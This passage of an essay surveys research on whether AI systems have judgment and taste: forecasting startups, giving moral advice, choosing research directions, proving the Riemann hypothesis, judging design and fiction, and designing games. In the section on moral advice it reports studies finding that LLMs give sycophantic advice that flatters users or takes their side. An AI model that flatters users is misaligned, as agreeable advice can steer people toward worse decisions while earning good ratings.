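| best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the predicted order matched the result perfectly, and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated. Gemini's lead over the managers was far too large to attribute to chance, but its lead over the best investor just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Averaging Gemini's ranking with the best investor's made the forecast worse, lowering the correlation to 0.67. A repeat with 26 other projects, which tested only LLMs, gave somewhat lower correlations, but Gemini and several versions of GPT-5 again did well.

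The ranking of forecasters changes if they are judged by how well they picked the winners. Kickstarter results are very uneven, and these projects raised between $10 and $481,926. The managers' top five raised 85% as much as the actual top five, while the best investor's top five raised 50% as much. The managers were bad at ranking the mediocre projects but spotted most of the big ones. Someone with money for five projects would have done about as well by following the managers as by following most of the successful LLMs. Which forecaster is better therefore depends on which mistakes matter most, and one can't tell that from the forecasts alone.

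I think this is good evidence that LLMs can predict what a crowd of buyers will pay for, at least from a tidy summary and a few weeks ahead. Csaszar and colleagues accept that their task may suit pattern recognition better than judging a new business model in an industry that barely exists would. They also didn't ask the LLMs which projects deserved funding, which is a different question because a gadget can raise half a million dollars and still arrive two years late or be something people don't need.

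An LLM that picks the better of two ventures four times out of five may still run either of them badly, because acting well over many decisions is harder than making one forecast. *Business Arena* (2026) put 15 leading models in charge of a simulated business and had them decide what to buy, how to price it and when to spend. They lost money in 51% of all runs, and only four models kept their starting capital in every trial. The best model's average final worth was $188,488, about nine times the worst model's, but the best strategy designed by human experts earned more than twice as much. Some models with the same final worth differed in how they assessed the market or in how reliably their decisions followed those assessments.

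### Advice that people like

Moral advice has no measure of success equivalent to money raised, so researchers usually ask people what they think of it. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's New York Times column. GPT-4 answered each one after seeing a single example of Appiah's style. The 187 people who judged the answers included academics who work on ethics, four pastors, a rabbi, MBA students and members of the public. Those who rated answers separately found Appiah's and GPT-4's about equally useful. Those who had to choose between the two, without knowing who wrote them, picked GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. The experts picked it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

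A second experiment, with 642 members of the public, varied whether people saw the answers and knew their sources. When asked in advance whether they would prefer advice from an expert or an AI, people chose the AI in 27% of cases. When they read both answers with the sources labeled, they chose the AI's in 47% of cases, and without labels, in 54%. Part of the rise from 27% may be due to a change in wording, because the first group said whose advice they would prefer and the others said which answer was more useful. The wording was the same for labeled and unlabeled answers, so the difference between those results shows that some people marked the advice down only because an AI had written it.

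In four dilemmas, people liked the AI less after reading its answer. These questions tended to be less emotional, such as whether to move somebody's unattended beach gear. Appiah had told the reader plainly what to do, while GPT-4 had been more abstract. Preferences therefore depended on how the advice was given as well as what it said, and Meincke and colleagues say their study cannot separate the two.

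People can also be persuaded by moral advice from a source that has no stable view. *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* reports that an early version of the chatbot argued both for and against sacrificing one life to save five, depending on how the researchers worded the question. The advice still influenced what users thought.

Advice that people like does not always lead to good outcomes, partly because they rate it before they see the results. At that point they can judge whether it is clear, kind and close to what they already thought. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes research in which LLMs gave more sycophantic advice than people did, flattering the person asking or taking their side. It also cites evidence that after a 20-minute conversation with an AI about health, careers or relationships, people report following its advice, though they seldom adopt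 moral advice that comes with bad reasons.

Suppose 100 people ask whether to leave their jobs, and 70 of them already lean the right way. Suppose also that they like being agreed with and follow the advice they get. An adviser who agrees with everyone pleases all 100, and 70 choose well. An adviser who is right 90% of the time, whichever way the person leans, agrees with only 66 of them, but 90 choose well. A preference model trained on these people's ratings would learn to favor the adviser who always agrees.

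The ratings also leave out everyone except the person asking. A man who asks whether he must repay his sister may prefer the answer that lets him keep the money, and his sister does not rate it. In Meincke's experiments, the raters were not the people with the problem, which removes some of that bias but also means that the result did not affect them.

A better test would be to give some people the AI's advice and others the columnist's, then find out a year later how things had gone. Researchers could judge advice about changing jobs by recording pay and satisfaction. But to judge advice about whether to tell a friend that her husband is having an affair, they would first have to decide how much the friend's peace of mind counts against her right to know, and that is roughly the question the reader asked the columnist.

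## Whether AI can tell which research is worth doing

Scientists leave better records of their choices than people facing moral dilemmas do. Journals accept or reject papers, and researchers cite some papers hundreds of times and others never. Several groups have used these records to train or test AI systems for research taste, the judgment of which problems, directions and methods are worth a researcher's time. The systems predict fairly well how a field will judge finished work, but are much worse at proposing what the field will do next.

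### Learning from citations and journals

Tong and colleagues, whose idea generator learned from citations, first trained the judge that scored its ideas. They took 2.1 million papers from an online archive and made 720,341 pairs, matching papers from the same narrow field and about the same date. In each pair, the paper with more citations counted as the better one. They left out pairs where the difference was fewer than eight citations or less than 30% of the more-cited paper's total.

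The judge reads both titles and abstracts, writes out some reasoning and picks a paper, without being given any criteria for what makes a paper important. It makes several attempts at each pair. An attempt scores 1 for picking the more cited paper and 0 otherwise. Training makes attempts that score above the average for that pair more likely. If three attempts out of eight are right, training shifts the judge towards the reasoning behind those three. If all eight are right, the pair has no effect.

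In one test, the judge compared a new algorithm for training LLMs with a method, published a week later, for producing training data. It correctly chose the algorithm, on the grounds that methods for producing data go out of date faster. A researcher deciding which to build on might well reason the same way.

The main test used 1,000 new pairs with larger citation gaps. The winner in each pair had at least twice as many citations as the loser, and at least 32 more. The judge saw each pair in both orders and had to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The judge scored 82.7%, compared with 69.7% for the same model before training and 81.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Its lead over GPT-5.4 was only 11 pairs out of 1,000, which could easily be luck.

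The judge did just as well on papers published in 2025, after its training data ended. Training also helped when both papers came from the same computer scientist, so the judge had probably learned more than how to recognize work from famous laboratories.

Even so, the score measures only how often the judge can identify the more cited of two finished papers when the citation gap is large. The test leaves out close calls, where a funder most needs help. Most abstracts also report results, so the judge often knows how a project turned out, which a funder can't know when deciding whether to support it. Citations depend partly on how well known the authors are, and some important papers go years without many.

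Gong and colleagues tried to come closer to the decision of whether to pursue an idea. They reduced each article to a short pitch with its question and theory, and removed the methods, results and names. The models then had to guess which of four tiers the article's journal belonged to. The trained model was right 59.2% of the time in management research, and LLMs given written criteria averaged 31.1%. Six of the eleven LLMs never put a pitch in the bottom tier.

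People found the task hard too. In management, 48 journal editors and editorial board members were right 36.2% of the time individually and 41.6% by majority vote. A panel of 174 junior researchers was right 40.8% of the time by majority vote. In the other seven fields, which had no human panel, the best trained model's score ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

The trained model's lead over the editors is less impressive than it looks. Only about three experts rated each pitch, and the majority vote covers only the 89 of 120 pitches that did not end in a tie. Editors normally read the methods and results before deciding, but here they had to guess from a pitch which tier a paper had ended up in. They agreed much more on which pitches were stronger than on where to draw the lines between tiers.

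A deeper problem is that each article is labeled by its journal's tier, so a mediocre article in a leading journal counts as exceptional. An editor who thinks leading journals overrate a certain kind of theory would score worse for rating it lower, while a model that had picked up the journals' bias would score better. The result shows that a model can predict journals' decisions more accurately than a few of their editors can, but not that it can identify what journals should publish.

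A model like this could still be useful for sorting, because its more confident predictions were more likely to be right. When Gong and colleagues kept only the 10% of predictions in which the trained models were most confident, accuracy averaged 94.6% across the eight fields. But a model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 was right only 46.7% of the time on articles from after June 2025, and it chose the top tier about 50% too often, because journals had become harder to get into.

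### Proposing the next project

A judge can only choose among existing ideas. Tong and colleagues used their judge to train an idea generator through the tournaments described earlier, in which an idea's reward is the share of the other ideas in its batch that it beats. The average reward in a batch is always one half, regardless of the ideas' quality. A batch of eight poor ideas still has a winner, and training makes the generator more likely to produce ideas like it.

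A panel of three other LLMs preferred the trained generator's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. But a generator trained with a judge that had never learned from citations also beat the untrained version, 73.0% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from training the generator to produce ideas an LLM judge prefers, and a smaller part from the citations. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the ideas.

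A harder test is to compare AI proposals with what researchers went on to do. For *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. AI agents using six LLMs searched it and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals. The team then compared these with 11,566 papers that people in the same areas published between January and August 2026.

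They measured agreement on reading by the overlap between reference lists. If a proposal and a paper each cite 20 works and share five, the overlap is 5 out of 35, or 14%. Each proposal got the score of its closest paper, and each paper got the score of its closest proposal. Scoring the papers too kept a group of agents from scoring well with proposals that all covered one small part of the field. To measure agreement on ideas, one LLM summarized each document's type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and plan, and another decided which of these matched. Matches that are rare among human papers, such as a shared approach, counted for more.

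The 2026 papers overlapped with one another by only 16% to 21% on references and 11% to 14% on ideas, depending on the area. Zhong and colleagues call this overlap the human level. The AI proposals reached about 26% of that level on references and 18% on ideas, so their overlap with human ideas was only around 2%.

The agents found the researchers' problems more often than their solutions. One human paper dealt with LLMs that use only some of their components for each word and lose time loading those not in memory. The researchers retrained the part of the model that chooses components so that it favored recently used ones. One AI proposal addressed the same problem by predicting which components to load in advance, without changing the model. Another proposal from the same LLM matched the human solution, but such matches were rare. In machine learning systems, the area this example comes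 from, 28% of human papers shared a problem with another human paper and 4% shared an approach. When Zhong and colleagues assigned topics to agents running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agents' proposals covered 1.8% of the human papers' problems and 0.1% of their approaches.

Each group of agents wrote 300 proposals, while the areas had between 1,136 and 5,188 papers, so a human paper could be matched with more human papers than AI proposals. When Zhong and colleagues checked this by enlarging some groups until they had as many proposals as the area had papers, agreement rose only slightly. A bigger reservation is that most of the six LLMs were small or mid-sized, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The strongest models of late 2026 might do better, although the newer models among the six matched fewer human ideas than the older ones.

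Low agreement might mean that the agents had found good ideas that people had missed. To test this, 11 reviewers scored 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half 2026 papers, without being told which were which. Each document received two reviews. The scores below are out of 100.

| Source | Presentation | Contribution | Expected success | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 papers | 62.5 | 54.0 | 70.7 | 49.5 |
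| all AI proposals | 58.2 | 45.3 | 50.4 | 38.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.0 | 63.5 | 61.7 | 46.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 30.2 | 17.7 | 35.9 | 22.5 |

The AI proposals were nearly as well presented as the human papers, but reviewers doubted that the proposals would work. Proposals that matched no human paper did worst, trailing unmatched human papers by 26 points on expected success, while matched proposals trailed the papers they matched by 15 points. This counts against the explanation that the agents were ahead of the field.

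The comparison favors the human papers, however, because their authors had usually tried the idea and decided it was worth publishing, while the AI proposals were untested. Reviewers could also often tell the two apart, and they may give lower scores to work they suspect is AI-generated. They labeled the AI proposals as AI-generated in 86% of reviews, though they said the same of the human papers in 39%.

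### Why recognizing a good idea is easier

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, studied a task between judging finished papers and proposing new work. For each of 19 recent machine learning papers, they gave eight LLMs the project's goal, its results so far, and two possible next steps, one recommended in the paper and one taken from a similar paper. One project had trained an AI to search biomedical papers. The paper recommended giving it tools that scientists use, such as a way to follow citations, and the alternative was to let human experts approve or redirect its decisions.

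Across 80 such choices, the LLMs matched the authors' choice 45.0% to 67.5% of the time. As in Tong's test, an LLM had to pick that option in both orders to count as a match, so random guessing would score 25%. The LLMs picked the other option in both orders 15.0% to 36.2% of the time, and otherwise their answer changed with the order.

Ten people who tried 23 of the questions chose the authors' option in 61.1% of their answers. They saw each pair in only one order, so guessing would score 50%. Scored the same way, Gemini 3 Pro, the LLM that agreed with the authors most, would have gotten about 76% on the full set. The samples are too small and too different to conclude that it beat the people, but it clearly was not far behind them.

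Agreement with the authors may be weak evidence of taste, though. Using an automatic measure to pick the option closer in meaning to the project description would have selected the authors' option in 64 of the 80 cases (80%), more often than any of the LLMs did. The other option may also have been better, so Trehan and Chopra call their measure alignment with the authors rather than accuracy.

Some of the gap between judging and proposing follows from arithmetic. Suppose there are 1,000 possible approaches to a problem, one good and the rest equally poor, and a judge scores them all with errors that follow a bell curve. Suppose it would score the good approach above any given poor one 83% of the time, which is about the accuracy of Tong's judge. It would rank the good approach first only about 4% of the time, because at least one of the 999 poor approaches would usually score higher by chance.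 The good approach would be in its top twenty about a quarter of the time, compared with 2% for twenty drawn at random. The judge would therefore help an expert who could read twenty proposals, but a system that had to commit to one approach would usually choose a poor one.

In this calculation, the judge also starts with a list that contains the good approach. An AI agent has to come up with the list itself, and Zhong's results suggest that it often leaves out the approaches people choose. By contrast, for both papers in each of Tong's pairs, somebody had already thought of the idea, judged it worth months of work, got some result and written it up, so the judge only had to make the last and easiest comparison.

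The task may not explain the whole gap, because the studies also used different models and covered different fields. Tong and Gong trained their judges on past verdicts, while Zhong's agents had no training in predicting what a community would do. An agent that wrote hundreds of approaches and used a good judge to select among them might get closer to what researchers choose, but none of these experiments tested that combination against later human work.

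### Whether matching a community is the right test

Matching researchers' choices more closely would be an improvement only if researchers choose well. Zhong and colleagues use "research taste" descriptively, for the choices a community makes, and say that a high match does not by itself imply good research.

In the paper's own results, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six LLMs but received the lowest ratings from reviewers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash received the highest ratings, though it matched among the fewest. Reviewers read only sixteen proposals from each model, so the exact order may not hold up. Still, anyone who chose a research assistant from these six by matching would have picked the one reviewers rated lowest. One possible reason is that a vague proposal matches other people's problems more easily than a detailed one.

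A research community also has no single taste for AI to match. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to choose between pairs of proposals. Two of them made opposite choices on some of the same pairs. One might care more about novelty, for example, and the other about how widely a method would apply. A model with a single standard must get one researcher's choice wrong on each of those pairs.

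Fan and colleagues therefore adapted a general model to each researcher, using 15 of that person's choices. Weighted by the researchers' confidence, the model's agreement with them on new pairs rose from 68.0% to 69.3%. With only 70 test pairs, that gain is too small to show that the adaptation worked. The results do suggest that a general standard can match many of the researchers' choices, even though the researchers sometimes flatly disagree with each other.

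An original idea is even harder to test by matching, because at first it may match nobody. The unmatched proposals in Zhong's study were the natural place to look for such ideas, and reviewers thought them the least likely to succeed. But the reviewers belong to the same field, so if the whole field were wrong about an approach, they would probably be wrong about it too.

Trying research ideas gives better evidence of their worth than judging proposals. Zhong and colleagues cite research by Si and colleagues in which AI ideas at first had an advantage over human ones, but the advantage narrowed once researchers carried them out. Any test that stops at the proposal can mislead, even when the ideas are human, because a panel that reads only proposals can reward the ones that sound best.

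A funder could test whether an AI system can tell which research is worth doing by setting aside money for thirty small projects. A panel would choose ten, the AI would choose ten from the panel's rejects, and a lottery would choose ten from whatever remained. If the AI's choices did no better than the lottery's, the AI would have added nothing to the panel's judgment. If they did nearly as well as the panel's, the panel would have been rejecting good ideas. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a good result, but they could look at what the projects had found instead of what people expected them to find.

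### Who chose the problem in AI mathematics

Mathematics makes part of this easier, because a computer can check a proof regardless of anyone's opinion of it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof is one of the greatest achievements of AI so far, so it is worth asking which parts took research taste and who supplied it.

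People had chosen the problem long before. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and nine months before the proof appeared, *The Riemann Hypothesis* (Connes, 2026) surveyed 165 years of attempts on it. The hypothesis was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each. In his announcement, quoted in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Alpöge said that the hypothesis's "shadows have guided mathematicians for 150 years". Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that a model had helped it solve the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium Prize Problem. A company that wants to impress people has good reason to work on problems they already consider important.

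Alpöge and Claude both seem to have contributed to the approach. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Alpöge described guiding Claude until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". It is unclear from this description how many of the decisive steps were Alpöge's.

An earlier result shows Claude making more of these choices itself. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, Anthropic asked an internal version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, all lie on one line. Claude could not prove this, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the nontrivial zeros lie on the line, up from a previous best of 41.6%. Anthropic called the result an "unintended byproduct" of the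 request.

Along the way, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 other copies of itself vet its work, according to Scientific American. Some of this may have involved judgment about which approaches to pursue, but persistence can make up for poor taste when attempts take little effort and failures are easy to detect. If each idea had one chance in 200 of working, 650 attempts would produce at least one success about 96% of the time. A biologist who needs a year and a laboratory for each attempt can't try hundreds of ideas and has to choose much better.

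Claude also showed some ability to recognize what it had found. According to Anthropic, it was skeptical at first but then offered to write up the result as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two of the company's mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, worked out how the result related to earlier research. Recognizing the advance did not take exceptional taste, since anyone who knew the record was 41.6% could see that 67.2% was a big improvement. It was harder to judge what the advance would lead to. The number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from such approaches to the hypothesis itself, and Anthropic did not expect one either.

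In November, nobody needed to ask whether a proof of the hypothesis would matter, but people still have to judge which of its ideas are worth learning. The original proof runs to more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré, and Alpöge released it as code rather than as a conventional paper. The headline of TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) calls it unreadable to humans. A computer check establishes that every step is valid, but it does not identify the three or four steps that a number theorist could use on another problem.

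None of this shows that Claude is bad at choosing problems, because Anthropic chose the problem for it. In a fair test, an AI system would pick its own questions, and researchers would wait to see whether mathematicians found the answers useful, which could take a long time. Zhong and colleagues compared their AI proposals with work published over the following eight months. If someone had compared Riemann's 1859 paper with what other mathematicians published in the eight months after it, they would probably have found no match for his hypothesis.

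## Whether AI can judge art and design

A computer can check a proof written in Lean, but nothing comparable can check whether a novel is good. People still argue about novels as if some opinions were better than others. Two eighteenth-century philosophers explained how such arguments could make sense, and their explanations imply different requirements for a machine that judges art.

### Hume's critics and Kant's demand

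In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume accepted that beauty depends on how people respond, but denied that every response counts equally. His standard is the "joint verdict" of good critics, who have good sense, an eye for fine detail, practice, wide experience comparing works, and no prejudice. He illustrates the eye for fine detail with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel and like it, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

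Researchers can test for most of the qualities Hume looked for in a critic by checking which flaws the critic notices and whether irrelevant details change the verdict. A machine that feels nothing could still predict the verdict of Hume's critics, though it would not be one of them, because they take pleasure in what they judge. It would not need to rank every work in a single order, since Hume thought a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at either age.

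In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that a person must feel pleasure in something himself to judge it beautiful. Someone who says he likes sweet wine speaks only for himself. If he calls a building beautiful, he claims that everyone ought to agree, although he has no rule or proof that could make them. If a hundred people praise the building and he feels no pleasure in it, he may begin to doubt his taste, but he cannot call it beautiful on their word.

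A forecast that 90% of visitors will admire a building is not a judgment of taste in Kant's sense, because it concerns what people will feel rather than what they ought to feel. On his view, nobody can delegate such a judgment to a machine or to another person, so judging art for oneself has a value that accurate forecasts can't replace. An editor sorting unsolicited manuscripts only needs to know whether a program's verdicts match those of good critics, which is Hume's question.

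### How closely models match expert critics

In *AUV-Bench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran what amounts to Hume's key test on web pages. They planted known faults of typography, spacing, color and layout, then showed models the clean and damaged versions of each page. Claude Opus 5, the best of twelve models, picked out the damaged version about 91% of the time, but it identified every kind of fault and its location in only 24.7% of the 660 cases. When two other models scored pages one at a time, the damage left their overall score unchanged in more than 83% of cases.

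On undamaged pages, the leading models' scores correlated at 0.50 to 0.57 with professional designers' ratings. This is about as strong as the proxy's correlation in the slush-pile example, so these models could usefully cut a thousand designs to twenty but would be unreliable at picking the best one.

Agreement between AI and human judges looks better in *FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), in which eleven models designed app screens in Figma, a program that professional designers use. Designers compared the results in pairs without knowing which model had made which. Three AI judges scored the same work against 22 written criteria, and the design that the designers preferred got the higher score in 77% of comparisons.

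Many of those comparisons were easy, though. Designers chose Claude Opus 5.5's work in 78% of its comparisons and Gemini 3.5 Flash's in only 14%. Based on the ratings Huang and colleagues report, always picking the generally stronger model's design, without looking at it, would have matched the designers' choices about 69% of the time. Looking at the designs raised agreement by only about eight percentage points.

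A test that is too easy can hide whether a model has any taste. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, found that a program that always chose the first item would have scored 95.6% on their pilot, because the better item came first in that share of the pairs. A clue in the file names was enough to score 91.2%. After they randomized the order, all five models still scored 100% on books, brands and technical work, because those pairs were so easy that the human experts had all agreed.

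Close calls are much harder for AI to judge. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), two panels of five professional designers compared images from four current generators on nine criteria, such as typography and mood. None of the nine existing AI systems tested agreed with the panel's majority more than 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. These were fairly small models and specialized scoring programs, so the strongest models of 2026 might do better. Part of the problem was that the six LLM judges often favored an image because of its position. When the researchers swapped the two images, these judges chose the same side in 44% to 87% of pairs.

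A small model trained on the designers' verdicts reached 61.1%. Zhu and colleagues compare this with 74.1% for a single designer, but that figure counts the designer's own vote as part of the majority. If only the other four designers set the verdict and a tie counts as half, a single designer scores about 60% on the same data. The trained model therefore did about as well as one more designer would have.

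That is a low bar, because two designers from the same panel agreed on only about 58% of pairs. *DesignPref* (2025) found similar agreement, 62.4%, among trained designers comparing app screens. This disagreement does not refute Hume, because the panels' choices fit a weak shared preference with a lot of individual variation, rather than a split into camps with opposite tastes. There seems to be a joint verdict on these images, but five designers are too few to establish it reliably.

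AI judges of fiction have a different bias. In a blind test reported in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated human and AI stories about equally on most qualities, while an LLM strongly favored the AI stories. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested whether the training that makes a model's own prose predictable also makes it prefer predictable prose, and did not detect such a shift. However, when asked which story was more creative, every trained judge failed a basic competence check that the models had passed before that training.

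Models also describe art better than they interpret it. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models*, tested 15 models on works from six traditions. The models' criticism got worse as it moved from what a picture shows to what it means in its culture, and it was better on Western art than on other art. In *CArtBench* (2026), models' commentaries on 86 Chinese artworks fell well short of experts' commentaries. An editor who only wants a ranking could accept this weakness, but it matters more to one who wants to know why a model rated a work highly.

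### How developers buy experts' verdicts

AI developers now pay for the kind of data that helped the small model in *TASTE*. According to Fast Company's *The remarkably human task of giving AI ‘good enough’ taste* (2026), Surge asks published poets to compare AI-generated poems side by side, rate them and comment. Developers then train models on these ratings as preference data. Contra, a hiring platform whose staff co-wrote the *TASTE* study, started a similar business in 2026. It says leading designers, writers and video editors can earn about $50 to $250 an hour from such work. Figma asks its own designers for examples of what they consider "good" and "great".

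Choosing the experts is also a matter of taste. Nick Heiner of Surge told Fast Company that the result depends on the people who run the process as well as on the raters. The people running it decide whom to hire, what to tell them to look for and whose choices count for more. If a company hired fifty poets who disliked rhyme, its model would learn to rate rhyming poems lower. Critics of Hume have long raised a similar problem. Hume defines good work by what good critics like, but it is hard to recognize a good critic except by whether he likes good work.

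The people who sell these verdicts disagree about what models can learn from them. Contra's co-founder Ben Huffman says LLMs will never make something new and truly tasteful "because they just don't have a pulse." Edwin Chen, who runs Surge, thinks models with taste are inevitable and will arrive very soon. Both have a commercial interest in the question, and a blind comparison of two posters could not test the reason Huffman gives.

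### Taste as the last human advantage

Much of the technology industry sides with Huffman on this. Paul Graham, a co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote in February 2026 that once everybody has the means to produce things, "the big differentiator is what you choose to make." OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called taste "a new core skill". The argument is that as AI makes production easy, knowing what is worth producing becomes the scarce and valuable skill, and that people will have this skill.

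It is plausible that good judgment will become more valuable, and this resembles the result in Agrawal's model that better prediction can make knowing the payoffs more valuable. But it does not follow that machines cannot supply that judgment.

In *Why We Like Things*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Nguyen (2026) quotes both men and argues that people who talk this way seldom explain what taste is. Many of them expect AI to write novels and make feature films, which takes taste as well as technique, yet they are convinced that taste is irreplaceable. She argues that they use the word to mean something like money or rank, which winners have more of than other people. She remembers a startup where people partly credited the company's success to its designer furniture and conversations about fashion.

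The literary scholar Leif Weatherby told Nguyen that LLMs already incorporate judgments of taste, such as the literary criticism in their training data and people's ratings of their answers. He attributed the industry's faith in taste to "anxiety on the part of industry leaders" whose own products threaten to make everyone's skills, including theirs, less valuable.

Nguyen finds an earlier version of this anxiety in Britain in 1835. British factories made more goods than anyone else's, but French products dominated the luxury market, and the politician William Ewart attributed this to French taste. A parliamentary committee's report led to public design schools and to museums such as the V&A. Politicians of the time treated taste as something a country could teach. If people can learn it from examples and correction, the claim that machines never will needs an argument beyond the slogans.

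### A market for computer games

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested the claim experimentally in *Creative destruction*. In three studies with 1,025 participants, people and AI designed more than 1,600 computer games, and consumers offered real money to play them.

In the first study, 296 amateurs each started with a plain black-and-white game, such as one resembling Tetris. They improved it by sending three rounds of messages to an AI coding agent, trying out each new version before writing the next message. For the games that AI designed alone, an LLM received one instruction, to make the basic game "much more creative, engaging, and fun to play". It wrote a paragraph of ideas but had no chance to test or revise anything. The same coding agent built these games, so the study mainly compared the people's ideas with the LLM's.

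The participants then acted as consumers, each stating the most they would pay to play a new game for at least a minute instead of the basic one. A computer drew a random price of up to a dollar, and they bought the game at that price if it was below their limit, so they had no reason to understate its value to them. On average, they would pay $0.47 for a game AI had designed alone and $0.37 for an amateur's.

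After the first experiment, Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 180 people in creative jobs, a group they added to their plan in August 2026 (AEA RCT Registry, 2026). A separate group of 549 consumers valued games from all three sources. They valued the professionals' games 0.16 standard deviations below the AI's, compared with a gap of 0.31 for the amateurs' games in the first study. If the offers followed a bell curve, a random offer for an AI game would be higher than one for an amateur's game about 59% of the time and one for a professional's about 55% of the time.

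Consumers also rated the AI's games as more fun, more polished and more creative than those of either group. The AI led even among the most highly valued games, so there was no sign that a few brilliant human designers made up for the rest.

Before seeing the AI's work, amateur designers predicted that their own games would fetch 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals predicted 17 cents more. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before they had played its game. They were therefore better judges of ideas than one would infer from the prices alone, since they recognized the better idea even though they hadn't come up with it.

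Watching the AI at work had mixed effects on the designers. Consumers rated the games designers made afterwards as more fun, creative and polished, though any increase in what consumers would pay was too small to distinguish from chance. The designers' pride in their games fell by 0.14 standard deviations, and they would pay less to have the games posted on a public website. Amateurs were at least moderately proud of about 81% of their designs, so replacing them would take away a source of pride even if every consumer got a better game.

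The experiment provides less evidence about whether AI can judge art, because designing a game mixes generation with selection. The LLM had to produce one good idea and did not have to choose among finished games. A direct test would have a person and an LLM each pick a favorite from the same twenty games, then measure which pick consumers would pay more for. The human side was also weaker than the word "professionals" suggests, because only 51 of the 180 worked in video games and everyone had minutes rather than months to work.

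Consumers usually played for about a minute, which favors games that make a strong first impression. Hume's evidence of lasting quality was that readers still admired Homer two thousand years after he pleased Athens and Rome. Measuring willingness to pay also gives every consumer equal weight, whereas Hume would have listened to the few who knew games well.

Critics and ordinary readers sometimes reach opposite verdicts. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers, nearly all from graduate writing programs, compete against LLMs at writing fiction in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. The writers also judged the passages blind, and preferred the human ones in 82.7% of cases when the LLMs worked from a prompt. The 131 lay judges preferred the AI's, often because they were easier to follow. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) cites a similar finding that readers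 liked ChatGPT's poems because they were more accessible.

The writers' preference reversed after the LLMs were trained further, using developers' tools, on each author's complete works. The same writers then chose the AI's passages 62% of the time, and some came to doubt their ability to recognize good writing. Lay taste may explain part of the AI's success with games, but in this case experts also preferred the AI's work once it was better trained.

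### Whether buyers want a human author

People might keep a role in making art, even without better taste, if audiences prefer work because a human made it. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this by telling some consumers who had designed each game. The AI's lead was 6.8 cents when consumers did not know and 6.0 cents when they did. Consumers who were not told could not guess who the designer was. Telling consumers that their money would go to the human designer made no detectable difference. But the estimate is imprecise and does not rule out a preference for human work worth six or seven cents a game, which is about as large as the AI's lead.

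Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, found a gap between what people say about human authorship and what they pay for. All 654 participants read the same story by GPT-4, but half of them believed the novelist Jason Brown had written it. Those who knew AI had written it rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, with the biggest differences in authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. Yet they offered almost exactly as much money as the other group to read the ending, were willing to do as much dull typing for it, and spent about as long reading. More than a third of participants said they would pay more for human writing, but the label made no detectable difference to their offers either.

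Other research points towards a preference for human work. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of survey respondents said they would pay more for human work, though they didn't have to actually pay. East Carolina University's *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art* (2026) reports that consumers valued human artwork more than AI art. ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) describes listeners who enjoyed and even preferred AI music until they learned that AI had made it.

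The two experiments with real money involved a few cents and a few minutes of entertainment. Abel and Johnson also asked readers for offers halfway through the story, when they already wanted to know the ending, so the experiment didn't measure how many would have refused to start it. Someone who spends $5,000 on a painting may be paying for a connection to the painter, or for something to tell visitors about. Neither experiment tested that kind of purchase, where human origin probably matters most.

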